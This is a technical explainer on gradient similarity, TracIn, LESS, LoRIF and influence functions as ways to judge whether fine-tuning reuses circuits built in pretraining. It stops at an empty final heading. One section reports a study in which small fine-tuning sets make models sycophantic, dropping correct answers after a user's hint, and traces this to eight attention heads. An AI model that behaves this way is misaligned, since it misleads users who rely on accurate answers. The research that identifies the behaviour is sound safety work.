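# Gradient similarity between fine-tuning data and pretraining data as a measure of relatedness

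## What does it mean for fine-tuning to reuse what pretraining built?

Gradient similarity measures how closely two pieces of training data are related for a particular neural network. It compares the adjustments each text would cause if the network trained on it, not the texts' topics. The score is higher when the two adjustments point in more similar directions. Researchers use these scores to choose training data for language models and to trace a model's behaviour back to documents it learned from. A more ambitious use is to compare fine-tuning data with pretraining data to judge how much fine-tuning builds on pretraining.

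A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers start from random parameters and run the model over a huge body of web pages, books and code, adjusting the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as conversations with an assistant or solved arithmetic problems. Post-training is a wider term for all training after pretraining, including training on preferences and rewards.

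### Gradients and the angle between them

The loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on an example. It is high when the model gives the right tokens a low probability. For a fixed example, the loss depends only on the model's parameters. The per-example gradient lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, which is how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so a training step moves the parameters the opposite way, by the gradient times a small number called the learning rate. The same example has a different gradient after more training, so a similarity score means little without the checkpoint (the saved state of the model) used to compute it.

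Gradient alignment is the cosine similarity of two gradients. It is calculated by multiplying their matching entries, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the gradients' lengths. Suppose a model has two parameters, and a fine-tuning example has the gradient (3, 4) while a pretraining document has (4, 3). The matching entries give 12 + 12 = 24, and both gradients have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. A document with the gradient (−4, 3) is at right angles to the example and scores 0, and one with (−3, −4) points the opposite way and scores −1. Length doesn't affect the score, so a document with the gradient (40, 30) would also score 0.96.

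One training step on the fine-tuning example, with a learning rate of 0.01, moves the parameters by (−0.03, −0.04). The example's loss falls by about 0.25, and the first document's loss falls by about 0.24, even though the model did not train on that document in this step. The second document's loss stays roughly the same, and the third's rises by about 0.25. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule that a step on one example lowers the loss on another if the product of their gradients is positive. The derivation treats the loss as linear over the step, which is a fair approximation for one small step but may not hold over thousands.

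### Components and interventions

This arithmetic treats all parameters alike, but in a real model they belong to parts with different functions. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers in which attention heads move information between token positions and blocks of neurons transform it at each position. A component is a head, a neuron or an identifiable set of weights. A mechanism, or circuit, is a set of components that together carry out a computation.

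The induction circuit, which Barez and colleagues describe, is a small example. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. One head copies information about each token to the next position, so C's position also holds information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in a later layer uses this information to find C's position and retrieve C.

A head may attend to a likely-looking word without the model needing that head, so researchers intervene to test it. In ablation, the blunter method, they set a component's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and see whether the behaviour breaks. Activation patching is more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves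 its internal activity, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activity with the saved values. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component was carrying information about the landmark. Because both prompts are English statements about a place, the swap barely disturbs the parts that handle grammar, which ablation could easily damage.

Patching activity from a bad run into a good one tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while patching from a good run into a bad one tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can disagree, partly because some models have backup heads that become active when a main head fails. In a case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation alone would have captured less than a third of the main head's importance.

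Circuits are also incomplete explanations, typically accounting for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues. A task can also have more than one circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched the small model GPT-2 for circuits that identify which of two people in a sentence receives something, and found one with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. The two shared only 96 connections, and each solved the task perfectly on its own.

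### The entity-tracking study

Fine-tuning reuses what pretraining built if the fine-tuned model performs the new task using components that pretraining had already formed, as shown by intervening on those components. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed example from entity tracking. The model reads a list of what is in each of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and must then complete "Box F contains the".

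"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" starts with Llama-7B before any fine-tuning and looks for the attention heads it uses to name the object in a given box. Working backwards from the output, the study replaced activity on the paths between attention heads with activity from scrambled versions of the task, and kept the heads whose corruption most reduced the probability of the correct object. Pruning left 72 heads in four groups. One group seems to read the structure around the box labels, two find and pass on the position of the correct object, and the last fetches the object at that position.

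The researchers then tested the same 72-head circuit in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B was tuned on user conversations, while Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were tuned on the same arithmetic data. Goat-7B was tuned with LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and FLoat-7B was tuned without it. In each model, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average and measured accuracy on 500 problems. They divided this by the whole model's accuracy to get the circuit's faithfulness.

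| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | 72-head circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (without LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 0.01 or less, so the result depends on which heads are used. The arithmetic models were fine-tuned on sums, yet their accuracy at tracking boxes rose from 0.66 to 0.82. In Goat-7B, the old circuit alone scored 0.73, higher than the whole of the original Llama-7B, so its heads had evidently become better at tracking boxes.

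The original 72 heads did not account for everything, though. When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat-7B and FLoat-7B afresh, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72, and the additional heads performed the same functions. Finally, they copied the output of the object-fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B, which then reached the accuracy of the fine-tuned models.

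This is good evidence of reuse, but it covers only one task, one base model and three models fine-tuned from it. The circuit includes only attention heads, and all the neuron blocks were left running. Llama-7B could also do the task fairly well before fine-tuning, which may matter a great deal. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose mathematical tasks that pretrained models do badly and followed the circuits through fine-tuning. Most components stayed in the circuit, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Whether this counts as reuse depends on whether the connections are considered part of the mechanism. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) go further and argue that when a task is wholly new to the model, the neurons that look important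 before fine-tuning differ drastically from the ones that govern the result.

Overlap between the most important attention heads before and after fine-tuning is weaker evidence of reuse than it looks, because overlap can be high even between unrelated tasks. Gupta and Gupta (2026) note this in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, where they trained models to follow the prompt when it contradicts what the models have memorised. In a model with 336 heads, seven of the eight most important were the same before and after supervised fine-tuning. The same was true after training on preferred and rejected answers. They therefore also removed the heads for following the prompt, which lowered the score on that task by 6.76 points, compared with 0.35 on a pure recall task. Their starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so "pre-existing" in the title does not imply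 that pretraining formed the heads.

### Two readings of a high score

These findings about reuse come from locating model components and, in the stronger cases, intervening on them, not from comparing fine-tuning gradients with pretraining gradients. That work is slow, and researchers must repeat it for every task. A gradient score is far easier to obtain for a new dataset, but its usefulness depends on what a high score means.

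Under the reuse interpretation, high gradient alignment between a fine-tuning set and some pretraining documents shows that the new task will use the same components the model already uses for those documents. One reason to think so is that a gradient has an entry for every parameter, so if two gradients have large matching entries among the weights of one attention head, the same change to that head would help with both texts.

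The more modest reading concerns only the loss. A positive cosine means that, at this checkpoint, a small enough gradient step on either dataset lowers the loss on both. This can happen for mundane reasons, such as a shared language or layout, so it is compatible with reuse but gives no particular reason to expect it.

The readings differ because a gradient shows where a change would reduce the loss, which need not be where the computation takes place. Suppose a component has strength *a* and the loss on some example is (1 − *a*)². At *a* = 1, the loss and its slope are both zero, so the component adds nothing to the gradient. Yet the model depends on it completely, since switching it off raises the loss to 1. A low score therefore cannot rule out reuse, and a high score does not establish it by definition.

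An intervention can distinguish the reuse reading from the loss reading. If the reuse reading is right about a pair of datasets, disabling the components the model relies on for the pretraining documents should damage the new skill much more than disabling the same number of other components. The loss reading does not imply either result.

### What is at stake for side effects

The loss reading may be enough for someone who only wants to lower the loss on a target task. Predicting side effects is harder, because a component that fine-tuning strengthens or activates may also contribute to behaviour that nobody was training.

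Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied a case of this kind. Language models often show a simple form of sycophancy, abandoning a correct answer when the user adds a hint such as "I think the answer is B". The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a hint. In chat format, the model then gave way to hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Even 200 examples of computer code raised the rate to about the same level. Resetting eight attention heads to their activity on the prompt without the hint reversed 54–73% of the changed answers, while resetting random heads reversed at most 3%.

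The heads seem to predate the assistant training. Most of the pretrained models that Gupta and colleagues tested already followed hints in plain text, and replacing these heads' query and output weights in an aligned model with the pretrained versions barely changed its behaviour. In chat format, the pretrained models rarely answered correctly, so they had few correct answers to abandon. The 200 examples appear to have extended an existing tendency to follow hints to the chat format. The evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, and the circuit had only a modest role in free-form answers.

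A developer who screened those 200 examples by topic would have found nothing about agreeing with users. Suppose the developer also computed the examples' gradient alignment with pretraining documents and found a high score for forum threads in which people defer to one another. On the reuse reading, that score is a warning about specific heads, which the developer could then test. On the loss reading, it means that the next small step will make the model slightly better at predicting such threads, which is little evidence of how an assistant will treat a mistaken user. Gupta and colleagues did not compare gradients with pretraining data, so their experiment does not show whether such a score would have revealed the problem.

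Fine-tuning can also damage abilities it was not meant to change, and the amount of damage depends on the training method as well as the task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs. At peak performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base model's circuit than the models trained by supervised fine-tuning. A developer who knew which components the new task would use could check before training which other abilities depend on them. If the developer knew only that two losses fall together at the start of training, they would have to measure the damage afterwards.

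## How is gradient similarity computed, and what does it measure?

Suppose a model takes one training step on text A. Gradient similarity estimates how much this changes its loss on text B. Write *a* and *b* for the gradients of the two texts at the same checkpoint, and η for the learning rate. The step moves the parameters by −η*a*. If the step is short, B's loss is close to a straight line along it, and the change is the dot product of B's gradient with the movement:

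change in B's loss ≈ −η (*a* · *b*)

Gradient similarity is symmetric. A gradient step on a pretraining document is estimated to help a fine-tuning example exactly as much as a step on the example would help the document, so the score can't be used to tell which of the two builds on the other.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, tested the straight-line assumption on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They compared the estimated and actual change in loss on 100 test images at each training step and found a correlation of 0.978.

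### Dot products, cosines and averages

The dot product of two texts' gradients equals their cosine multiplied by the lengths of both gradients, so it depends on the size of the gradients as well as how closely their directions agree. For a short training step on text A, the cosine equals the resulting fall in text B's loss divided by the fall from an equally long step on B itself. A cosine of 0.1 means that a short step on A lowers B's loss a tenth as much as a step of the same length on B would.

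Many researchers prefer the cosine because gradient lengths vary for reasons that have little to do with content. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), some outlying examples have very large gradients, so dot products overstate their influence. In *LESS*, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that an answer's gradient, which is the average of its tokens' gradients, gets smaller as the answer gets longer. If each token's gradient is a part common to the whole answer plus independent noise, averaging over more tokens cancels more of the noise. Xia and colleagues treat this as a simplified account because real tokens are not independent.

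For BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the examples with the highest dot products averaged 19 tokens, compared with 105 in a random sample, and training on them gave worse results than training on the random sample. Ranking by cosine similarity instead raised the average to 101 tokens. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, ranking by cosine still selected examples of only 15 tokens, but the correct answers on that exam are single letters.

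In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) derive the dot product as a first-order estimate of the effect of further training. Their derivation gives no support for dividing by the gradients' lengths, as the cosine does. They also trained models further with and without particular examples, and the dot product generally predicted the differences better than the cosine did. The dot product is better suited to estimating how much a loss will change, and the cosine to measuring whether two texts push the model's parameters in similar directions.

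The average dot product over all pairs from two datasets equals the dot product of their average gradients, but the same isn't true of cosines. Suppose a fine-tuning example has the gradient (1, 0) and two pretraining documents have the gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3). Each document has a cosine of 0.32 with the example, but their average gradient is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with it. Averaging cancels the part of the documents' gradients that differs, so two datasets' average gradients can have a high cosine even when the gradients of individual texts are only weakly aligned.

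### Adding up the effect over training

A score from one checkpoint describes a training step at that point only. TracIn, which Garima and colleagues introduced, adds up the effects over a training run. In its ideal form, it records how much the loss on a test example falls or rises each time the model trains on a particular training example. If every step uses one example, these changes, summed over all training examples, exactly equal the total fall in the test loss.

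The ideal version would require researchers to choose the test examples before training and measure their loss at every step. The practical version uses the first-order estimate at a few saved checkpoints:

score = η₁ (*a*₁ · *b*₁) + η₂ (*a*₂ · *b*₂) + … + ηₖ (*a*ₖ · *b*ₖ)

Here *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the two gradients at the first checkpoint, and η₁ is the learning rate around that time. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the ideal version unrealistically assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time. For larger batches, Garima and colleagues divide the estimated effect among the examples in the batch. Barez and colleagues note that using selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

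The choice of checkpoints affects which examples stand out. Garima and colleagues used TracIn to look for mislabelled images in a classifier's training data. An early checkpoint flagged more deer and frogs, and a later one flagged more trucks, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. Checkpoints saved after the model has converged add little because the gradients are tiny by then, and a score from the final checkpoint alone can be noisy. In the digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores more closely than the last one did.

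TracIn can also score an example that the model never trained on. Garima and colleagues interpret this score as the influence the example would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint. When researchers apply the formula to a fine-tuning example and a series of pretraining checkpoints, they therefore estimate the effect the example would have had as part of pretraining. This estimate doesn't measure how pretraining affects what the model later does with the example.

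People outside the company that trained a model often have only its final parameters. Wei and colleagues argue that a gradient score computed from these can show only how sensitive the finished model is to a training example, not what the example contributed during training. They compared such scores with the results of actually training the models further. On small tabular datasets, first-order scores agreed well with the results at the start of further training, but the agreement declined as training went on. Agreement was much weaker for an image classifier and for BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to tell positive reviews from negative ones. A score taken at the end of pretraining may therefore predict the effects of the first few steps of fine-tuning fairly well, but those of later steps poorly.

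### What a match consists of

Most of a transformer's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a matrix of weights. For one token, the layer's input is a vector *x*, called its activation. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for calculating gradients, computes an error vector *e*, which holds the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the layer's outputs. The weight that connects input *j* to output *i* multiplies *x*ⱼ and affects the loss only through output *i*, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is *e*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. The layer's gradient for that token is the matrix of all these products, called the outer product of *e* and *x*.

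Now take a second token with activation *x*′ and error *e*′. Multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding them up gives (*e* · *e*′)(*x* · *x*′), an identity that Garima and colleagues use to speed up the calculation. The length of each gradient is the length of its error times the length of its activation, so the cosine factorises in the same way:

cosine of gradients = cosine of activations × cosine of errors

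The activation reflects what the layer has received about the text so far, and the error reflects how the layer's output would have to change to make the right tokens more likely. Suppose two tokens have similar activations, with a cosine of 0.9, but nearly unrelated errors, with a cosine of 0.1. Their gradients have a cosine of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If two other tokens have activations with a cosine of only 0.3 but errors that point in the same direction, their gradients have a cosine of 0.3. The second pair's gradient similarity is more than three times as high, although its activations are much less alike.

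The signs of the two cosines also affect the result. If the activations have a cosine of 0.9 and the errors have a cosine of −0.8, the gradients have a cosine of −0.72. The layer receives almost the same input from both texts, but the texts call for opposite changes to its output. If both cosines are −0.5, the gradient cosine is 0.25. Similar activations would support the reuse reading more directly, because they suggest that the layer is working with the same features. But the gradient score can be low or negative even when the activations match, and it can be moderately high when they don't.

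*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) splits the dot product for a whole network in a similar way. One factor measures how similar the two examples are according to the model, and each example has another factor that measures how strongly its loss responds to the model's output. If the model already predicts a text confidently, that text's response factor is near zero, so its dot product with any other text is small, however similar the two are.

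Texts have many tokens, and a layer's gradient for a text is the sum of the outer products at all its positions. The dot product for two texts is therefore a double sum, with one term for every position *s* in the first text and every position *t* in the second:

*a* · *b* = Σₛ Σₜ (*e*ₛ · *e*′ₜ)(*x*ₛ · *x*′ₜ)

A 200-token example and a 1,000-token document produce 200,000 terms in each layer, one for each pair of tokens. The cosine for the whole texts is no longer the product of two cosines, since the terms have different sizes and signs. Terms with large errors count most, so a few badly predicted tokens can determine the score of a long document. Positive and negative terms also cancel, so a score near zero may mean that the texts have nothing in common, or that they agree strongly in some places and conflict in others. The dot product for the whole model is the sum of the layers' dot products,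 and layers with larger gradients have more weight.

### The average pretraining gradient

Near the end of pretraining, the average gradient of many pretraining documents is a poor reference for comparing fine-tuning with pretraining, because pretraining drives that average towards zero. At an exact minimum of the pretraining loss, the average would be zero and a cosine with it would be undefined. Real models usually stop short of a minimum, as Wei and colleagues note, but by the time they stop, the average can be tiny compared with the gradients of individual documents.

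Those individual gradients can remain large while they cancel each other out. Yeh and colleagues measured this in a small classifier of news articles. They added up the lengths of the steps each training example would have caused alone, then divided the total by the distance the parameters moved between checkpoints. The ratio was 2,555 for the weights and 16,789 for the biases, which are constants added to the layers' outputs. Part of the gap may come from batching, since a batch moves the parameters by the average of its examples' steps, not their sum. The figures would differ for a language model, but large individual gradients with little net movement are what one would expect late in pretraining.

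A very short average gradient is hard to estimate from a sample. Suppose individual gradients have a length of about 1 and the true average has a length of 0.01. With 1,000 random documents, the sampling noise has a length of about 1/√1000, or 0.03, which is three times the length of the true average. The estimate has a cosine of only about 0.3 with the true average, so a fine-tuning set's cosine with the estimate would mostly measure alignment with noise. Using 10,000 documents would raise the estimate's cosine with the true average to only about 0.7.

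The average of a fine-tuning example's dot products with all the pretraining documents equals the example's dot product with their average gradient. That gradient is near zero, so the dot products average to roughly zero. Unless they are all close to zero, some are positive and others negative. Almost any fine-tuning example will therefore align with some pretraining documents, so finding a few that do is not evidence of a special relationship.

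When the first-order effect is so small, the curvature of the loss can decide the outcome. Let *p* be the average pretraining gradient and *a* the fine-tuning gradient. A more complete estimate of what one fine-tuning step does to the pretraining loss is

change in pretraining loss ≈ −η (*a* · *p*) + ½ η² (*a*ᵀ*Ha*)

where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of the pretraining loss's second derivatives, and *a*ᵀ*Ha* measures how sharply that loss curves upwards in the direction of *a*. Take a dot product of 0.02, a curvature term of 50 and a learning rate of 0.001. The first part is −0.001 × 0.02 = −0.00002. The second is ½ × 0.000001 × 50 = +0.000025. The pretraining loss rises by 0.000005, even though the alignment is positive.

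With a learning rate of 0.0005, the two parts would be −0.00001 and +0.00000625, so the loss would fall. But smaller steps only postpone the rise. If fine-tuning continues in roughly the same direction, the first part grows in proportion to the distance and the second, which comes from curvature, in proportion to its square, so the second eventually outweighs the first.

Individual documents and averages over narrower groups, such as Python code or biographies, make better references than the average over all pretraining data. A group's average gradient can be far from zero even at the minimum of the whole pretraining loss, because the gradients of other groups cancel it. Alignment with a group's gradient at least relates to an identifiable kind of text.

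### Making the score affordable

Full gradients take up a lot of storage. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, put the storage for a single gradient of a 1.2-billion-parameter model at about 4.7 gigabytes, so a million would take about 4.7 petabytes. LESS avoids storing full gradients by using shortcuts, some of which change what the score measures. It compares candidate fine-tuning examples with a few examples of a target task, not with pretraining data. Xia and colleagues applied it to a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers, mainly using the pretrained model Llama-2-7B.

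LESS first warms up the model by training it on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs (passes through the data). Xia and colleagues save a checkpoint after each epoch and calculate all gradients at these four checkpoints. When they used gradients from the original pretrained model instead, the selected data was hardly better than a random choice, with an average test score of 46.2 against 46.0, compared with 49.3 after the warm-up. They suspect that gradients change substantially at the start of instruction tuning. This is a problem for comparing fine-tuning and pretraining gradients at the end of pretraining, although the test without warm-up also had to leave out the Adam correction described below, which may explain part of the drop.

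The warm-up uses LoRA, and LESS keeps only the gradients of the LoRA adapters, which have 135 million parameters, or 1.95% of the model's total. Each adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, *BA*, to a weight matrix. If *G* is the gradient for the full weight matrix, the gradients of *B* and *A* are *GA*ᵀ and *B*ᵀ*G*, up to a constant. Any part of *G* that both products remove cannot affect the score. The adapters are also attached only to attention matrices, so gradients for the weights of the neuron blocks do not count towards the score. Two texts may therefore have similar gradients in LESS but different gradients in the rest of the model.

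The calculation then corrects for the optimiser, because most developers fine-tune language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second to get the step. This enlarges the steps of parameters whose gradients are usually small. Suppose a candidate has the gradient (4, 0.4), and these are also the typical sizes of the two parameters' gradients. Adam moves both parameters by about the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). If the target task has the gradient (0, 1), the candidate's raw gradient has a cosine of 0.10 with it, while its Adam step has a cosine of 0.71.

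LESS compares the target's gradient with the candidate's Adam step, computed with the running averages from the warm-up. This makes the score asymmetric, and part of every candidate's step comes from earlier training examples. In a comparison that used the whole pool for the warm-up, using the Adam step improved the average test score only from 49.7 to 50.5.

LESS then shrinks each vector from 135 million numbers to 8,192 by multiplying it by a matrix of random +1s and −1s, a method called random projection. Each new number is a random mixture of all the old ones. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such mixtures approximately preserve dot products if there are enough of them. With 8,192 numbers, the typical error in a cosine is about 1/√8192, or 0.011. This error matters little when scores differ widely, but a cosine of 0.005 would be indistinguishable from zero.

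LESS averages the target gradients within each subtask, such as the five examples for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. It calculates each candidate's cosine similarity with these averages at four checkpoints and sums the results, weighted by learning rate. The candidate's final score is its highest on any subtask. Calculating the features for the whole pool took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and they filled 17.7 gigabytes. Selecting data for a new task then took less than a minute. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* that the main computational burden is running a forward and a backward pass through the model for every candidate in the pool.

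### Storing a document as if it were one token

Newer methods save space by using the outer-product structure of the gradients. LoGra, introduced in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), projects a layer's activations and errors separately before multiplying them, so it never has to build the layer's full gradient. If each projection has 32 numbers, the result is a 32 × 32 table, or 1,024 numbers per layer.

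*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses this table further. For a single token, the table is the outer product of two vectors. For a longer text, it is a sum of many outer products, but a single outer product, or the sum of a few, often approximates it well. LoRIF finds the best single-product approximation and stores only its two vectors, *u* and *v*, which takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The estimated dot product for two documents in a given layer is (*u* · *u*′)(*v* · *v*′), which has the same form as the formula for two tokens. In effect, the method treats each document in each layer as a single token with one activation and one error.

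This discards detail, but the smaller files leave room for larger projections. In tests on GPT-2, a small model, Li and colleagues found that extra storage improved the estimates more when they used it for larger projections than for additional pairs of vectors. When they scored 233,000 training examples against 1,000 queries, LoRIF took 7 seconds, while LoGra took 211 seconds, 96% of it to load gradients. They also applied LoRIF to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Their full score includes a correction based on the inverse of the curvature.

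Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) dropped that correction in *Follow the Gradient* because they only needed to rank examples. They compared fine-tuning examples to unsafe responses, using gradients from only the last four transformer blocks. The backward pass can stop at the earliest of these blocks, and they processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. Using only these blocks limits what the score can reveal about shared components. If two texts would both change the same attention head in an early layer, the score does not directly reflect it.

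### Selecting layers or projecting the full gradient

Hinterleitner and colleagues compared the two main ways of making gradients smaller: keeping only the gradients for some of the model's weight matrices, or projecting the whole gradient. They computed all gradients at the final checkpoint of a fully fine-tuned 1.2-billion-parameter OLMo model. The test used 988 of the model's fine-tuning examples and no pretraining data. For each example, they had another model write a paraphrase, then checked whether the paraphrase's gradient had a higher cosine with the original's gradient than with those of other fine-tuning examples. Each test had five candidates, chosen for their similar wording, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

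The full gradient identified the original in 99.3% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 21.8%, barely above chance, in a harder version where only the prompt was paraphrased and the fine-tuned model wrote its own answer. This may be because a model assigns high probability to text it has just written, so the errors are small and the gradient contains little information.

Random projection to 1% of the original size reproduced the full gradient's scores almost perfectly on the paraphrases, with a similarity of at least 0.999, but it also reproduced the full gradient's mistakes. Selecting weight matrices gave better retrieval. The researchers started with none and repeatedly added the one that most improved accuracy. This reached 99.8% accuracy on the paraphrases with less than 5% of the parameters, and about 36% on the model's own answers. Selection also took far less computing time, about 4 hours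 compared with more than 900 for the projections, or an estimated 300 if the gradients could have been stored and reused.

The search chose matrices by the same accuracy that the study reports, so part of the improvement may come from fitting these particular queries. Recognising a paraphrase is also a much narrower task than finding the pretraining documents that a new skill depends on. The differences between matrices are still informative. On the model's own answers, the neuron blocks' gate matrices averaged 25.6% accuracy, while the attention value matrices averaged 19.8%, slightly below chance. A whole-model cosine adds all the matrices together, so the rest can obscure a match in a few components.

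## What do influence functions add to a plain cosine?

A cosine treats all directions in parameter space alike, but the loss on a model's training data rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. If one example pushes the parameters in a flat direction, they can move a long way before the loss on the other examples rises much. Influence functions account for this by estimating how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more weight and training then settled at a new minimum.

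### From a zero gradient to an influence score

Let *J* be the average training loss, and suppose training has reached a minimum of it, where the gradient of *J* is zero. Now give one example, with loss *L*, a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum θ(ε), the combined gradient must again be zero:

∇*J*(θ(ε)) + ε∇*L*(θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is zero as well. At ε = 0 that gives

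*H*(dθ/dε) + *a* = 0, so dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹*a*

where *a* is the example's gradient and *H* is the Hessian of *J*. The effect on another text's loss is this movement multiplied by that text's gradient, *b*:

influence = −*b*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*a*

The example's gradient *a* pushes the parameters, and *H*⁻¹ determines how far they move. In a direction with curvature *h*, the opposing gradient from the training data grows by *h* for each unit of movement, so it cancels a push of size *a* after a distance of *a*/*h*. The dot product of this movement with the gradient *b* gives the change in the second text's loss. Because of the minus sign, that loss falls when *b*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*a* is positive. In a dataset of *N* examples, adding another copy of the example corresponds to ε = 1/*N*, and removing it corresponds to ε = −1/*N*.

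Dividing by the curvature can reverse the sign of the similarity. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) of two texts have a dot product of 9 − 1 = 8, and both have length √10, so their cosine is 0.8. If the training loss has a curvature of 9 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, the curvature-corrected product is 9/9 − 1/0.1 = 1 − 10 = −9. The result is negative because the parameters can move much further along the second axis, where the gradients have opposite signs, than along the first, where they have the same sign. Giving the first text more weight in training therefore raises the loss on the second.

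The cosine and the influence function are both correct, but at different times. Suppose the model keeps training by gradient descent with the extra weight in place and a learning rate of 0.1. The second text's loss falls at first, as the cosine suggests. The parameters settle almost at once along the steep axis but keep moving along the flat one. From the eleventh step, the second text's loss is above its starting value, and it keeps rising for hundreds of steps.

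### When the model is not at a minimum

The derivation assumes a single minimum, which neural networks rarely have. Many parameter settings may fit the data equally well, which makes the curvature zero in some directions and *H* impossible to invert. Developers also tend to stop training early, when the curvature may still be negative in some directions.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates something slightly different, the effect of adjusting the trained model to do better on one example, with penalties for changing its outputs on the training data and for moving its parameters. The resulting formula has the same form, but *G* + λ*I* replaces *H*. Here *G* is the Gauss–Newton matrix, the curvature the loss would have if the model's outputs changed linearly with its parameters. This curvature is never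 negative in any direction. The damping term λ*I* adds the same curvature, λ, in every direction.

The damping λ can determine the sign of a score. In the two-axis example, a damping of 1 changes the corrected product from −9 to about −0.01, and a damping of 10 changes it to +0.37. With very heavy damping, the examples rank in the same order as they would by plain dot product.

This version of the estimate is also more local. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss the formation of complex circuits and any global rearrangement of a model's representations. This is a serious limitation for studying reuse, because researchers can't use such a score to distinguish a task that reuses an old circuit from one that requires a new one.

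### EK-FAC

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the full curvature matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Iterative methods such as LiSSA avoid storing this matrix, but they may need thousands of steps for each query, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), an approximation from optimisation research, on four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

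EK-FAC starts by ignoring interactions between layers, so each layer has its own curvature matrix. Within a layer, the gradient for one token is the outer product of an error *e* and an activation *x*. If errors and activations vary independently, two much smaller matrices are enough to describe the curvature. One, *A*, holds the average product of every pair of activation entries, and the other, *S*, does the same for the errors. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights and a curvature matrix of 16 trillion entries, while *A* and *S* have only 17 million between them. The corrected product for two tokens is then, without damping,

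(*e*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*e*′)(*x*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*x*′)

This has the same form as the dot product of the two gradients, but with both factors rescaled. A feature that is strongly active in nearly every text makes *A* large in that feature's direction, so sharing it adds little to the score of two texts, whereas a plain cosine counts it in full.

EK-FAC partly fixes the crude independence assumption. It keeps the directions given by the eigenvectors of *A* and *S* but measures the curvature along each one directly, as the average squared gradient, which takes one number per weight. To correct a gradient, the program rotates it into these directions, divides each entry by the measured curvature plus damping, and rotates it back.

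The correction takes little compute once these measurements exist. Computing gradients for the candidate documents takes more, and covering a whole pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues scanned about 10 million sequences for most of their experiments and shared the work among many queries. They included only the weights of the neuron blocks. The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B consists of attention heads, so such a score would leave out their weights.

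### What the 2023 experiments found

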